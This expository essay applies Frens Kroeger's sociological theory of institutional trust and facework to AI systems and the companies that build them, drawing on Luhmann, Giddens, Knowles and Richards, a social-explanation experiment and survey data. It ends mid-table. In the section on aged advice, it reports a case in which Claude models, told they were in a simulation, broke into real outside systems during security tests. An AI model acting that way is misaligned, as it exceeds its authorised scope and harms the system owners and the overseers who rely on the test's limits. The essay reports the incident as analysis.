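# Frens Kroeger's theory of institutional trust, applied to AI systems and developers

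## How people come to trust institutions they cannot inspect

Institutional trust is the trust people have in an organisation or a whole field of expertise, as opposed to a person they know. Airline passengers, for example, usually have no training in engineering and have never met the pilot. They do not see the maintenance records, which would mean little to them anyway, yet they still board. The sociologist Frens Kroeger studies how people come to trust institutions in this way. His central concept is facework, the conduct by which an institution's representatives turn trust in themselves into trust in the institution. A representative here is anyone whose conduct outsiders read as typical of the institution.

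Kroeger teaches at Coventry University's Centre for Trust, Peace and Social Relations. A profile by REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms (*Frens Kroeger*, 2023), describes him as an assistant professor of trust research who works mainly on trust in impersonal systems and, more recently, on technology and security. He builds on the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) used his work to explain public trust and distrust in AI.

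In *Trusting Organizations*, Kroeger (2012) uses "trust" to mean making oneself vulnerable to another's conduct for reasons that are good but fall short of proof. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trust, whether or not anyone gives it. The best-known list of those qualities, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is ability, benevolence and integrity. On their model, a trustworthy person can do what others expect, intends to do it, and keeps consistently to principles. They had in mind colleagues who work together and can watch one another over time. An air passenger has no such opportunity and must come to trust in some other way.

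### Luhmann on trust, confidence and systems

In *Trust and Power*, whose part on trust was first published in German in 1968, Luhmann (2017) treats trust as an answer to a problem about time. The future holds far more possibilities than can ever become real, and a person who tried to prepare for all of them would never act. Trust lets people "prune the future" by reducing the number of possibilities they consider, which Luhmann calls more generally the reduction of complexity. For example, a passenger who trusts an airline stops planning for an engine fire, without having calculated the chance of one, and can think about the connecting train instead.

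System trust is the same attitude directed at an impersonal system, such as money, medicine or aviation. People accept a banknote without looking into the character of the shopkeepers who will have to accept it next. As Knowles and Richards summarise the idea, people assume that the system has its own mechanisms for keeping its members trustworthy, so they don't assess each member themselves.

Luhmann later complicated this picture by separating trust from confidence in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), an essay that dates from 1988. Someone who buys a used car or leaves a child with a new babysitter shows trust, because they know they could have done otherwise and go ahead anyway. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon shows confidence, because they have not considered the alternative at all. The difference is whether a disappointment would depend on the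 person's own choice, regardless of how probable it is. People blame somebody else when their confidence fails, but when their trust fails they also have to regret their decision. Luhmann adds that trust only comes into play where the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought, since otherwise ordinary calculation would settle the matter.

The same relationship can involve trust or confidence, depending on how a person sees it. A visit to the doctor may look like a risky choice, which takes trust, or like something one simply does when ill, which takes confidence. Everyone who takes part in an economy needs confidence in money, but saving or investing it in a particular way takes trust. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust, and that trust can turn back into confidence when voters decide that voting changes nothing. Luhmann thinks that people have no real option of staying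 out of large systems such as the economy or politics, so taking part in them requires confidence rather than trust.

If Luhmann is right that trust involves weighing alternatives, much of what people call trust in institutions is not trust. Giddens (2016), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, first published in 1990, accepts that trust and confidence differ but objects to how Luhmann divides them. He argues that trust is usually a continuous state and that few people weigh alternatives before each act of reliance. He prefers to call trust a particular type of confidence, one that rests on faith either in a person's honour or love or in the correctness of technical principles that the truster does not understand. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction matters in practice because a person who has an alternative can switch to it when disappointed, while a person without one can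 only complain. Kroeger uses "trust" in the broader sense and speaks of system trust even where people take the system for granted. *Unlocking the treasure trove* (Kroeger, 2019) argues that trust researchers can use Luhmann's insights about trust, including the contrast between trust in persons and trust in systems, without accepting his systems theory as a whole.

Luhmann noticed that people can think badly of "the bureaucracy" and well of their own bank or doctor. He suggested that such good small-scale experiences might protect a large system from losing public confidence, but he did not explain how. He wrote that sociologists know fairly well how to trace the influence of large structures on individual attitudes, but find it much harder to trace influence in the other direction. Kroeger (2017), in *Facework*, similarly complains that trust research has few concepts that can explain how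 trust in institutions arises or how it connects with trust between persons. He turned to Giddens to explain how individual attitudes influence large structures.

### Access points and the two meanings of facework

Giddens's expert systems are bodies of technical or professional knowledge that organise the surroundings people live in. Someone climbing the stairs at home relies on the knowledge of architects and builders. Someone driving to the airport and catching a flight also relies on road engineering, the computers behind the traffic lights and several other systems. Giddens says people rely less on the individual experts than on the authenticity of the knowledge they apply. This reliance rests partly on people's experience that such systems generally work, and partly on knowing that agencies license machines and monitor aircraft manufacturers. But he insists that it also involves an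 element of faith.

Most expert systems also have what Giddens calls access points, places such as a consulting room or an aircraft cabin where lay people meet the system's representatives. Everybody there understands that trust is really placed in the system. But the meeting reminds them that fallible people operate it, so the representatives' demeanour matters, as with the gravity of a judge or the solemn manner of a doctor. Giddens thinks the "calm cheer" of an air crew is "probably" as important in reassuring passengers as any number of statistics on air safety, though he had no measurement behind the comparison. An account of trust based purely on information would miss the possibility that the crew's manner calms passengers even though it gives them no information about metal fatigue.

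Giddens notes that professionals strictly separate what they do in front of the public from what they do backstage. They do this partly because they need quiet to concentrate, and partly because they prefer that the public not see how often luck and error enter into expert work. He remarks that patients would hardly trust medical staff so implicitly if they knew of every mistake on the wards. So a representative at an access point can fully reassure people even when the institution is in poor shape, and the representative's good manner does not guarantee that the institution deserves their trust.

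People can lose trust at access points as well as gain it. A householder whose heating engineers keep failing may learn to do the repairs herself. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may move to a savings account. But it is almost impossible to stop using a system as pervasive as money, so bad experiences with it may lead instead to what Giddens calls resigned cynicism.

Giddens called the work that representatives do at access points facework, a term he took from Erving Goffman. Goffman studied how people present themselves to one another. He used face to mean the favourable social value that a person claims in an encounter, and facework to mean whatever the person does to keep their conduct consistent with that claim. A pilot who jokes after a rough landing to cover embarrassment is doing facework in Goffman's sense. Giddens's version of the term concerns whether the joke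 makes anyone more willing to fly again. Kroeger found considerable confusion between the two meanings in the literature and proposed a formal definition to end it.

### From the representative to the institution

Knowles and Richards quote Kroeger's 2017 article, which defines facework as "the translation of interpersonal trust into trust which pertains to an institutional ...". This translation depends on how the institution's representatives behave. They act with some freedom, but outsiders see them drawing on the system's rules and resources as they find ways to signal trustworthiness. Representatives who showed no freedom would only be reciting, but if they relied on personal charm alone, people would trust them and not the institution.

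Kroeger had already described the steps in 2012, and an invented case illustrates them. Suppose a captain calls off a departure because of a doubtful instrument reading. She walks back into the cabin to explain her decision, and mentions that the airline's procedures leave it to her and that nobody will press her to change it. The passengers see a careful and candid person. At this point they trust her, but their trust in the airline has not yet grown.

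The passengers may conclude that they were lucky in their captain, or they may take her conduct as typical of captains at this airline, given how it selects and trains them and what it allows them to decide. If they take it as typical, they have begun to trust her as the holder of a role. Kroeger sees this role-based trust as the link between the person and the organisation. An airline that designs such a role and fills it sensibly looks trustworthy itself, so passengers can come to trust the airline too. On a later flight with a different captain, it takes less for them to trust the new person, because their trust in the airline has already ruled out some of the things that might have worried them. The new captain's conduct then raises or lowers their trust in the airline, and the cycle repeats.

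A second loop operates inside the organisation. Kroeger compares a representative's prescribed conduct to the compulsory figures of a skating competition and the improvised part to the free skate. If the captain's way of explaining the delay works well, colleagues may copy it, and after a while it may become the airline's normal practice and part of the prescribed role.

Outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a representative's conduct are prescribed and which are improvised. The organisation may benefit, because they can credit it with qualities that belong to the individual. But Kroeger thinks that when an outsider knows an organisation only through one representative, that person typically has to direct the credit towards it, by showing commitment to it or by making clear that colleagues would have done the same. An inadequate representative can damage trust in the organisation even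 when outsiders regard that person as untypical, because they may wonder what sort of organisation would employ such a person. Together, these claims imply that outsiders extend blame from a representative to the institution more easily than credit.

### Trust in an organisation, and why a script is not enough

Kroeger places organisational trust, which is trust in one identifiable organisation such as the airline in this example, between trust in a person and trust in a system such as aviation. Like system trust, it is trust in a social arrangement. Adapting a definition by the philosopher Bernd Lahno, Kroeger says that people who trust an organisation make themselves vulnerable to others whom it guides, based on what they know about its regular behaviour and the incentives and norms it sets.

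Trust in an organisation differs from system trust in two respects, which Kroeger takes from the sociologist Christian Morgner. An organisation is "addressable", which means that people can direct praise and blame at it. Trust in it is also "conditionable", which means that people can begin with small risks and decide whether to go further based on how the organisation behaves. Neither holds for a system as a whole. A traveller can compare two airlines, try one on a short flight and drop it after a bad experience, but cannot test aviation as a whole in this way and would not usually think of trying. System trust is diffuse and people take it for granted, whereas trusting an organisation involves considerably more reflection and attention to its competitors.

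Kroeger describes the levels of trust as nested. Trust in a captain typically builds on trust in the airline, and both build on trust in aviation. An organisation may therefore benefit from trust in the system around it, but it still has to earn the trust that sets it apart from its rivals.

Representatives earn much of the trust people place in an institution, but Kroeger thinks that giving them all a script based on what the good ones say fails. He follows Luhmann, who held that merely fulfilling a role is a weak sign of trustworthiness, and he criticises management advice that prescribes particular ways of talking and dressing. People want to feel that the representative is personally committed to them. Kroeger thinks an organisation can usefully give its representatives a core of recognisable gestures, which each representative adapts to the person and the history of the relationship.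 In his study of British book publishing, a majority of respondents mentioned learning a partner's "style", which might be a matter of literary taste or just of how the partner liked to work. Doing more for a partner than the job required was another effective signal. No script could produce either of these in advance, because both depend on knowing the particular partner.

This is hard to reconcile with Giddens's example of the air crew, whose cheerfulness he himself calls stereotyped. If scripts are so weak, the crew's routine should reassure nobody. Giddens and Kroeger may be describing different tasks. The crew have to maintain, for a few hours, trust that most passengers already had when they boarded, and acting as if everything is normal may be enough for that. Kroeger's publishers and their partners are building trust over years, in relationships where each side can find other partners.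 If so, a script may preserve existing trust but work poorly for creating it.

### Where the transfer breaks down

Kroeger's evidence for his account is the publishing study, a modest set of 21 long interviews with senior executives at some of the major British trade publishers and with some of their outside partners. It aimed to establish that his ideas had a basic validity. The most telling finding concerns editors, who often owe their success to close relationships with one or more bestselling authors. Kroeger reports that when a competitor poaches such an editor, it is not uncommon for the authors to follow. He takes this as a sign that their trust in the editor had never become trust in the publisher.

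The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An author could trust the old publisher and still leave because they valued the editor more or preferred the new publisher's terms. The departures do show that any trust these authors had in the publisher was too weak to keep them there once the editor had gone.

In the same study, a production director described a high-trust relationship between her publishing house and its main printers that had begun soon after the Second World War and lasted sixty to seventy years. Three other respondents confirmed her account, including the printing company's former sales director. Nobody had worked at either firm for the whole period, but newcomers had learned from colleagues how the two firms dealt with each other, so the trust continued after the people who started it had left. Kroeger (2013), in *How is trust institutionalised?*, describes trust at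 this stage as having a "life of its own". The author's trust in an editor had not reached this stage and could be lost if the editor left.

Senior publishing executives told Kroeger that close ties with important authors give an editor a great deal of power inside the firm. Representatives in that position have a motive to keep people's trust in them personal rather than let it extend to the organisation, and they can do so by appearing unconnected with the organisation or untypical of it. Managers in the publishers' newer central departments, such as sales and production, wanted to replace these individual relationships with a more formal approach and met resistance. Kroeger reads the dispute as a struggle over who controls trust. The managers had a point, but their remedy carries a risk according to his theory, because the personal element they hoped to reduce is a large part of what makes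 facework effective.

Even a perfectly loyal representative faces conflicting expectations from outside partners and colleagues. Partners want to see that the representative can make decisions with some independence and cares about the aims the two sides have agreed on. They also value the representative's influence within the organisation, because it suggests that the representative can keep a promise. Colleagues may suspect someone who gets on so well with outsiders, and may ask for proof of loyalty, such as driving a hard bargain. The representative cannot easily act differently toward each side, because both judge by the same business decisions. If the organisation responds by restricting the representative's freedom, it may lose the voluntary effort that made the facework succeed, and that effort is very hard to compel. Kroeger says that no ready-made solution exists, and leaves it to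 further research whether this conflict is built into all trust between organisations.

The worst outcome for an organisation is that outsiders keep trusting its representative but come to distrust the institution. Kroeger observes that this can happen when a trusted representative seems to feel a need to keep a distance from the organisation. Outsiders have reason to think the representative is honest and knows the organisation from the inside, so they treat that distance as evidence against it. In the earlier example, the captain who grounds a plane under the airline's own procedures also shows independence, but the airline gave her that independence and can share the credit. If she told passengers that she had defied the airline to ground the plane, they might admire her more, but they would have good reason to choose another airline next time.

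## Applying the theory to AI and the companies that build it

In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) reviewed the research on trust in AI and separated three objects of trust, which they call the technology, the organisation and the structures. If a bank's screening software rejects a job applicant, she may distrust the software, which could have misread her CV. She may distrust an organisation, either the bank or the company that sold it the software. Or she may distrust the structures, if she suspects that nobody sets rules for such software or checks whether firms obey them.

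Most of the work they reviewed was about the technology, although the three affect one another. People's opinions of a company influence how much they trust its AI, and people who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organisation behind it. But people who trust one do not always trust the others. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of international survey data, treats trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators as separate attitudes. It also cites work by Molina and Sundar, who found that distrust of humans can sometimes increase trust in AI. For example, a job applicant who thinks human recruiters are prejudiced might prefer to be assessed by software.

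In Kroeger's scheme, trust in the bank is organisational trust, because the applicant can blame the bank and apply elsewhere. Trust in the rules and regulators resembles system trust. Trust in the software has no obvious place in his earlier theory, which is about people and the social arrangements they represent.

### Why the public can judge AI only as an institution

The applicant did not choose the software and may never learn that the bank used it. Knowles and Richards think this is the public's normal position, writing that most people "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". People who cannot refuse a system cannot use refusal to pressure its maker to improve, although much research on trust in AI assumes that people will refuse products they distrust.

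Knowles and Richards then apply Toreini and colleagues' model of trust in AI to someone in this position. In that model, which builds on the ability, benevolence and integrity list, a person forms a belief about whether the other party is trustworthy, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. The applicant has trouble at every step. She lacks the expertise to judge the software, and even an expert could not monitor every AI system that affects her life. She knows too little about the risks to decide whether to accept them. She also has no action to take, because the bank will run the software whatever she decides.

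Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust AI as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules, regulators and other bodies that governs AI, as the public perceives it. They insist that this differs from trust in the companies. If companies release harmful systems, people will conclude that the institution has failed to control those companies. On this account, people distrust AI because they see nobody guaranteeing that it is safe, and their failure to understand how it works has little to do with it.

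A study of surveillance systems gives this some support. In *The Dynamics of Impersonal Trust and Distrust in Surveillance Systems*, Ellis, Harper and Tucker (2013) interviewed Londoners about living under surveillance and tentatively concluded that trust in such systems is hard to sustain because the systems lack access points and take specialist information to understand. The same is true of CV-screening software, where the applicant meets no equivalent of the pilot or the doctor.

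The argument fits chatbot users less well. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes generative AI interfaces as the most frequent point of human contact with AI. Someone choosing between two chatbots can try each on an unimportant task, compare the results and cancel a subscription, which is organisational trust in Kroeger's sense. But the same person has no say over the software that screens her job application. Knowles and colleagues recognise that one person can be in both positions. They note that users can adjust their trust with use, whereas people merely subject to a system may first notice it when it harms them. So Knowles and Richards's model still describes a large part of most people's dealings with AI, but it needs to be supplemented by Kroeger's account of organisations.

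### Symbols, norms and power

Knowles and Richards take from Giddens and Kroeger the idea that an institution's structure has three dimensions:

- **Signification** is the set of symbols by which people recognise what the institution is doing, as a white coat marks a doctor. A published fairness score for CV-screening software could be such a symbol.
- **Legitimation** is the set of norms and values that the institution upholds, which people can see when it punishes those who break them. An example would be the public withdrawal of screening software that discriminated against women.
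- **Domination** is power over things or over other people. A regulator has it if it can inspect the software and ban it.

People's trust depends partly on whether the three fit together. If nobody punishes firms for discrimination, the norm against it loses its legitimacy. If every company calculates its fairness score differently, people learn nothing from the score. People also trust power more when the system itself checks it than when they must rely on the goodwill of whoever holds it. In 2021 Knowles and Richards found AI weak in all three. Companies and governments had published many statements of principle without explaining how to put them into practice. Companies documented their systems mostly for their own purposes, and regulators had trouble enforcing even existing law against systems whose workings they could not see.

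Knowles and Richards also adapted a table from Kroeger's 2017 article to give examples of conduct that would build or erode trust in AI as an institution. They count companies, their employees, legislators and regulators as representatives of that institution.

| Dimension | Conduct that builds trust | Conduct that erodes trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domination | Emphasising human control over AI; pointing to its documentation and to outside audits | Making promises about what AI may one day do; explaining a model's workings to the public |
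| Legitimation | Celebrating good AI and the removal of bad AI; displaying certificates and stressing how rigorous the certifiers are | Hiding untrustworthy AI; issuing many separate self-certificates |
| Signification | Saying what "trustworthy AI" means and relating it to what worries the public | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; dwelling on disagreements about what fairness means |

The entry on certificates follows Kroeger closely. When a company stresses its certifier's strictness, it gives some of the credit to the institution, much as the captain in the earlier example credits her airline's procedures. When companies certify themselves, the public has no reason to think anyone else is in charge.

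The table also fits poorly with Kroeger's theory because it is mostly a list of messages, and Kroeger doubts that scripts create trust. A certificate on a website, for example, cannot adapt to the person reading it. This would matter less if people already trusted AI, as most passengers trust aviation. But Knowles and Richards believe that AI starts with a deficit of trust, because decades of stories about machines escaping their makers have given the public a bad first impression. If they are right, the messages have to create trust rather than preserve it.

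Their most surprising claim is that explaining a model's inner workings to the public erodes trust. They reason that such an explanation implies people need to understand the system to be safe from it, when checking it is the institution's job. They don't object to people challenging AI, and they welcome lawsuits. But they point out that a description of how a system computes doesn't show who decided it was good enough to use, or why.

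The evidence supports the weaker claim that explanations often fail to build trust, not that they destroy it. Knowles and colleagues cite findings that non-experts rarely trust explanations, and that explanations which helped people understand a model's errors did not raise their trust in it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust mixed. Some explanations are also useful for other reasons. If the bank tells the applicant which missing qualification would have changed the result, she can act on that without knowing how the software works. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues have since studied another alternative, social explanations, which tell people who governs a system and by what values.

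### Advice that has aged

Knowles and Richards advised representatives to make clear that people control AI and that its "intelligence" works only in very specific contexts. The advice was reasonable in 2021, when most AI systems did one task each. A company that said the same about today's general-purpose agents would mislead the public.

It has also become harder to assure people that AI is under human control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discusses four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People who are told that AI is under human control and then read about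 such a case have reason to doubt both the claim and the person who made it.

A better option from the table is to acknowledge harmful AI publicly and show that somebody dealt with it. An incident report could reassure people, as the captain's announcement did, if it explained who noticed the problem, who had the power to stop the test and what they changed. Even then, a company that investigates its own incident mainly earns trust for itself. People would come to trust AI as an institution only if they also saw that somebody outside the company could have made it act.

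### Trust that nobody has earned

Facework can succeed even when the institution does not deserve trust. Knowles and Richards count a certificate as good facework only if it is based on a genuine audit, but the job applicant cannot easily check this. Knowles and colleagues report a concern among researchers that audits based on statistical measures of fairness may themselves create unwarranted trust. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse labels for "trustworthy" AI as some companies misuse environmental labels.

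Knowles and Richards believe that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. This is plausible where people can detect a false claim and punish it. It is less plausible for the applicant, who by their own argument can do neither. They answer that trained auditors should check claims for her, so their case for public facework depends on having competent auditors first.

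In *Transformations and Revelations*, an ethnography of AI developers, Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore (2025) give some idea of what companies and researchers do in practice. They followed an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI in which they were partners, interviewing 22 people, observing meetings and reading the project's documents. They distinguish "transformation", the work of building trustworthiness into a system, from "revelation", the work of making it visible to others.

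The developers began with 81 requirements on matters such as privacy, security and transparency. One researcher said that a product could be accountable or explainable without meeting every principle. A developer at a smaller firm said that nobody there was in charge of legal questions, and several participants felt that regulation mattered less because their work was far from the market. However, data protection law came up regularly in the documents and meetings. Bruijne and colleagues found that legislation had the most effect when it included concrete directions and the threat of consequences such as fines.

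For revelation, the developers published code and data, spoke at conferences, maintained a website and designed explanations for different audiences. They also relied on reputation. One senior researcher thought EU funding added a "layer of trust" because projects have to compete for it, and that people would then look at the quality of the partners. This resembles Kroeger's nested levels, because a little-known project benefits from trust in the organisations around it.

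The developers valued explanations more than Knowles and Richards do. They admitted that an explanation might not fully capture how a model reached its output, but thought it still helped build trust. Bruijne and colleagues suggest that it also shows the developers' efforts to be trustworthy. Such an explanation could work as facework even if it told users little about the model, so it could also mislead them. The study did not measure whether any of these efforts made outsiders more trusting. Its fieldwork dates from 2021 and 2022, so it shows what developers believed would work shortly before chatbots became widespread.

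### Leaders and employees who voice doubts

Few people meet the staff of AI companies, so the public mostly knows them through the news, where chief executives and worried employees get much of the attention. Kroeger based his account of representatives on publishing, so applying it to these executives and employees is an inference, but they fit his description if outsiders take their conduct as typical of the company.

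In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training.

A chief executive who admits that the company's technology is dangerous looks candid. This builds trust in the company only if people believe that the company behaves in the same spirit. They may reasonably ask why the executive, who has so much power over the company, does not slow it down. The executive can answer that rivals would then overtake it, which may well be true. But that answer implies that the present rules are inadequate, so it gives people a reason to distrust AI as an institution even if they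 come to trust the speaker. Others will trust neither the speaker nor the institution. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which implies that the company wants rules that suit itself.

In a study of publishing, Kroeger found that the more effective signs of trust in business relationships were generally those that committed resources, and respondents rated payment in advance highly. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to delay a profitable model at its own expense. The finding suggests that this would be more convincing than a speech in favour of delay, which costs much less.

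Employees' doubts are a harder case for the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Outsiders might see one such employee as untypical, but many are difficult to dismiss, and outsiders will assume that these employees know the models well. This is close to the outcome Kroeger warns about, in which people trust the representative and therefore distrust the organisation.

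The companies could still gain trust, as the airline does when it accepts the captain's decision to ground the plane. In response to Axios, Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If they do so, and outsiders can see that employees' objections influenced the decision, the objections will look like part of a procedure that works. If the companies release the models over those objections, people will have good reason to believe the employees and distrust their employers. On Kroeger's theory, candour by itself mainly builds trust in the speaker, and the company gains trust only if it visibly acts on what the speaker said.

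### Whether a chatbot can do facework

Many users deal with an AI company only through its chatbot, so the chatbot looks like an access point. But Giddens's access points have people at them, and the definition of facework in Kroeger's 2017 article requires representatives who use their agency.

One view is that a chatbot cannot meet this requirement. Many philosophers hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, makes sense only towards someone who can have goodwill or respond to a commitment. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds that a machine may seem reliable and aligned with people's goals without having the intentions or moral commitments that users attribute to it. Kroeger's reasons for valuing agency also support this view. People learn something about an airline when its captain grounds a flight, because she could have kept quiet. A chatbot's frank admission of its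 maker's faults may tell them less, because the maker may have trained it to sound frank.

The opposite view starts from how people behave. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis describes AI as a "quasi-other", something people respond to almost as they would to a person. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, did little more than turn people's statements into questions, yet they responded to it emotionally and intimately. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say they trusted an AI, but not that they trusted the moon. Kroeger's definition concerns what representatives "are seen to" do, so a chatbot might qualify as one if users see it as exercising judgement. It also adapts each answer to the user rather than reciting a fixed script.

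*Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making* (Jeong and Hoffman, 2020) proposes a decision-making agent that does facework in Goffman's original sense, by helping its human partner avoid losing face. The paper mentions an algorithm that sometimes offered a worse option because it fitted the person's intuition better. This led to better performance over time than always recommending the best option. Such tact may make people trust the agent, but not necessarily the company behind it.

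Some evidence suggests that users connect AI systems with the companies that build them. Jonas, Greussing and Taddicken (2025), in *Disentangling (hybrid) trustworthiness of communicative generative AI as intermediary for science-related information*, found in interviews that people judging a chatbot's trustworthiness may also consider its developers and the organisation behind it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which customers' trust in a company affected their trust in its service chatbot. These findings resemble Kroeger's cycle between representative and organisation, but neither establishes that a good experience with a chatbot makes people trust its maker.

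The most defensible view is that a chatbot can have the effect of facework without being a representative in Kroeger's full sense. Its conduct may even affect trust in the company more than an employee's would. An airline passenger can blame a rude captain on bad luck and hope for a better one next time, but a chatbot's users know that the company offers much the same model to everyone. However, users who feel let down may blame the chatbot without thinking of the company at all, whereas a passenger knows to take a complaint about the captain to the airline. Everett and colleagues discuss a related worry, that treating AI as a trustworthy agent shifts responsibility away from its developers.

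## What experiments and surveys show about institutional grounds for trusting AI

If people trust aviation because they believe that somebody governs it, telling them who governs an AI system (a social explanation) may increase their trust more than telling them how the system works (a technical explanation). Kroeger and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment that they presented at a workshop on explainable AI in Vienna on 23 July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They expected people with strong digital skills to prefer technical explanations, people with weak skills to prefer social ones, and people in between to prefer a mixture.

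### Explaining an advertisement in four ways

The researchers first held four group sessions in which 24 people discussed systems they had come across, such as Alexa, face recognition and targeted advertising, and spent ten minutes writing down what they wanted explained. Some questions were about performance, such as how often a system makes mistakes. Others were about what data it collects, how well it protects that data, and who controls AI and under what laws.

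The researchers then wrote four kinds of explanation for targeted advertisements, one technical and three social. Most people know these advertisements and can judge them without expertise.

| Explanation | What participants read |
| --- | --- |
| Technical | The model chose the ad by adding up weighted factors: offline activity 30%, time of day 25%, interest in similar ads 20%, search history 20%, location 5% |
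| Certification | The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has certified the AI |
| Disclosure | You see this ad because you searched for carpentry tools; the system stores this information for 24 hours and uses it for nothing else |
| Integrity | We value your right to privacy, so we will not pass on your data |

The sentence about an earlier search gives the disclosure text a little technical context. All three versions of the disclosure text had such a sentence, as did one of the three certification texts and one of the three integrity texts. Kroeger and colleagues call these five texts combined explanations and the other four purely social explanations.

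They recruited 350 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 310 saw three ads with either technical or social explanations, and the other 40 saw three of each. After each ad, participants rated two statements from 0 to 5, "I am confident in the system" and "I like using the system for decision making". The trust score was the average of the two ratings. The statements come from a longer questionnaire that also covers reliability and predictability, but participants could not judge those because they never used the system.

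### Which explanations raised trust

The mean trust score was 2.32, a little below the middle of the scale. The type of explanation had no significant effect overall (p = .188), but its effect depended strongly on self-rated digital skill (Wald chi-square 40.573, df 4, p < .001). Technical explanations produced the lowest trust among people who called their skills "satisfactory", the bottom category, and the highest among those who called them "excellent". For people in the middle category, the type of explanation made little difference.

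A second analysis left out the purely technical explanations and compared those with social content. Combined explanations earned more trust than purely social ones for both certification (p = .005) and integrity (p = .045), although the integrity result is only just below the usual threshold of .05. Trust did not differ significantly between texts about certification, disclosure and integrity. Adding the technical sentence slightly raised trust in all three skill groups, although Kroeger and colleagues had expected the combined texts to appeal mainly to moderately skilled people. They suggest giving everyone the same social information and letting users choose how much technical detail they want.

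The weaker result for purely social explanations fits poorly with the comparison to aviation, where passengers manage without any technical context. One possible reason is that the sentence about carpentry tools explains why this person is seeing the ad, which is what people usually wonder, and it takes no technical knowledge to understand. Kroeger's objection to scripts may also apply, since any company could say it values privacy. The experiment tested whether information about institutions builds trust, but it did not test facework because it included no representatives.

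### How far the result reaches

Only 17.7% of the participants, about 62 people, were in the lowest skill group, and only some of them saw technical explanations. The finding that such explanations work worst for unskilled people is therefore based on a few dozen participants at most. Participants also rated their own skills, and all were skilled enough to use an online research platform. Kroeger and colleagues think the effects might be stronger in the wider population.

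The technical texts were also longer and more detailed than the others, so the less skilled participants may have disliked the amount of reading rather than the technical content. Because every disclosure text mentioned an earlier search, the results don't show how well a disclosure about data storage would have worked alone.

The stakes were also low, since a badly chosen ad does the viewer almost no harm. The participants therefore hardly needed trust in Luhmann's sense. A job applicant rejected by screening software has more to lose, and a statement that a regulator certified the software may not satisfy her.

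These limits matter for Knowles and Richards's claim that explaining a model's workings to the public erodes trust. The least skilled participants had lower trust after reading the technical texts than after the social ones, which fits the claim. But no group saw the ads without an explanation, so the technical texts could have lowered trust, or the social texts could simply have raised it. The most skilled participants showed the opposite pattern, and a little technical context raised trust at every skill level. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, also cites a study in the United Arab Emirates that found explainability significantly predicted trust in AI.

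Knowles and Richards could fairly answer that they were writing about trust in AI as an institution, whereas the experiment measured confidence in a single advertising system. Their claim would still be untested. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a list of weighted factors does little to reassure people who don't know how to interpret it.

### Persuasion and warranted trust

The ads were fixed and unrelated to the person viewing them. Trust scores changed because the explanations changed, while the system stayed the same. Participants who read about certification could not check it, and a company that sold their data could have shown them the same sentence. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive each text was, but could not measure whether people's trust was warranted, meaning that it matched how trustworthy the system really was.

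This applies to the skilled participants too. The technical text described how much weight the model gave to the time of day, but not whether their data was safe or the model was accurate. They still trusted the system more, perhaps because the text looked like information an expert would want.

The project's more ambitious aim, which Slocombe and Kroeger proposed in *Social Explainability for trustworthy AI*, was to find explanations that help users develop "appropriate trust". Testing such explanations would take at least two systems of different quality. Researchers could build one that deletes search data after a day and another that sells it, explain both to participants, and see whether participants trust the first more. A good explanation would lower trust in the bad system as well as raise it in the good one.

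Kroeger and colleagues warn that explanations can win trust from people who would withhold it if they fully understood the system. But they suggest that developing sophisticated technical explanations for the general public may be futile if social statements are enough to gain users' trust. This follows only if the goal is to gain trust. A social statement helps people trust the right systems only if someone has made sure it is true.

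### Whether belief in safeguards goes with trust

Surveys cover many more people and more serious uses of AI than the experiments do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey that bears on institutional trust, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped fund it. Each person answered questions about one randomly assigned topic: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

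Seven questions measured trust, for example by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output or share information about themselves with it. Four statements measured belief in safeguards:

- there is adequate regulation of AI
- the current law helps to make its use safe
- there are sufficient governance processes to protect against problems
- there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable

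Survey respondents also reported how much confidence they had in governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

Belief in safeguards correlated strongly with trust (r = .67), sharing about 45% of its variation. Confidence in the organisations correlated with trust somewhat less strongly (r = .54). Gillespie and colleagues combined the two into a single institutional factor and included it in a statistical model with three competing factors.

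| Predictor of trust in AI | Standardised effect |
| --- | --- |
| Belief in safeguards and confidence in organisations | .62 |
| Expected benefits | .23 |
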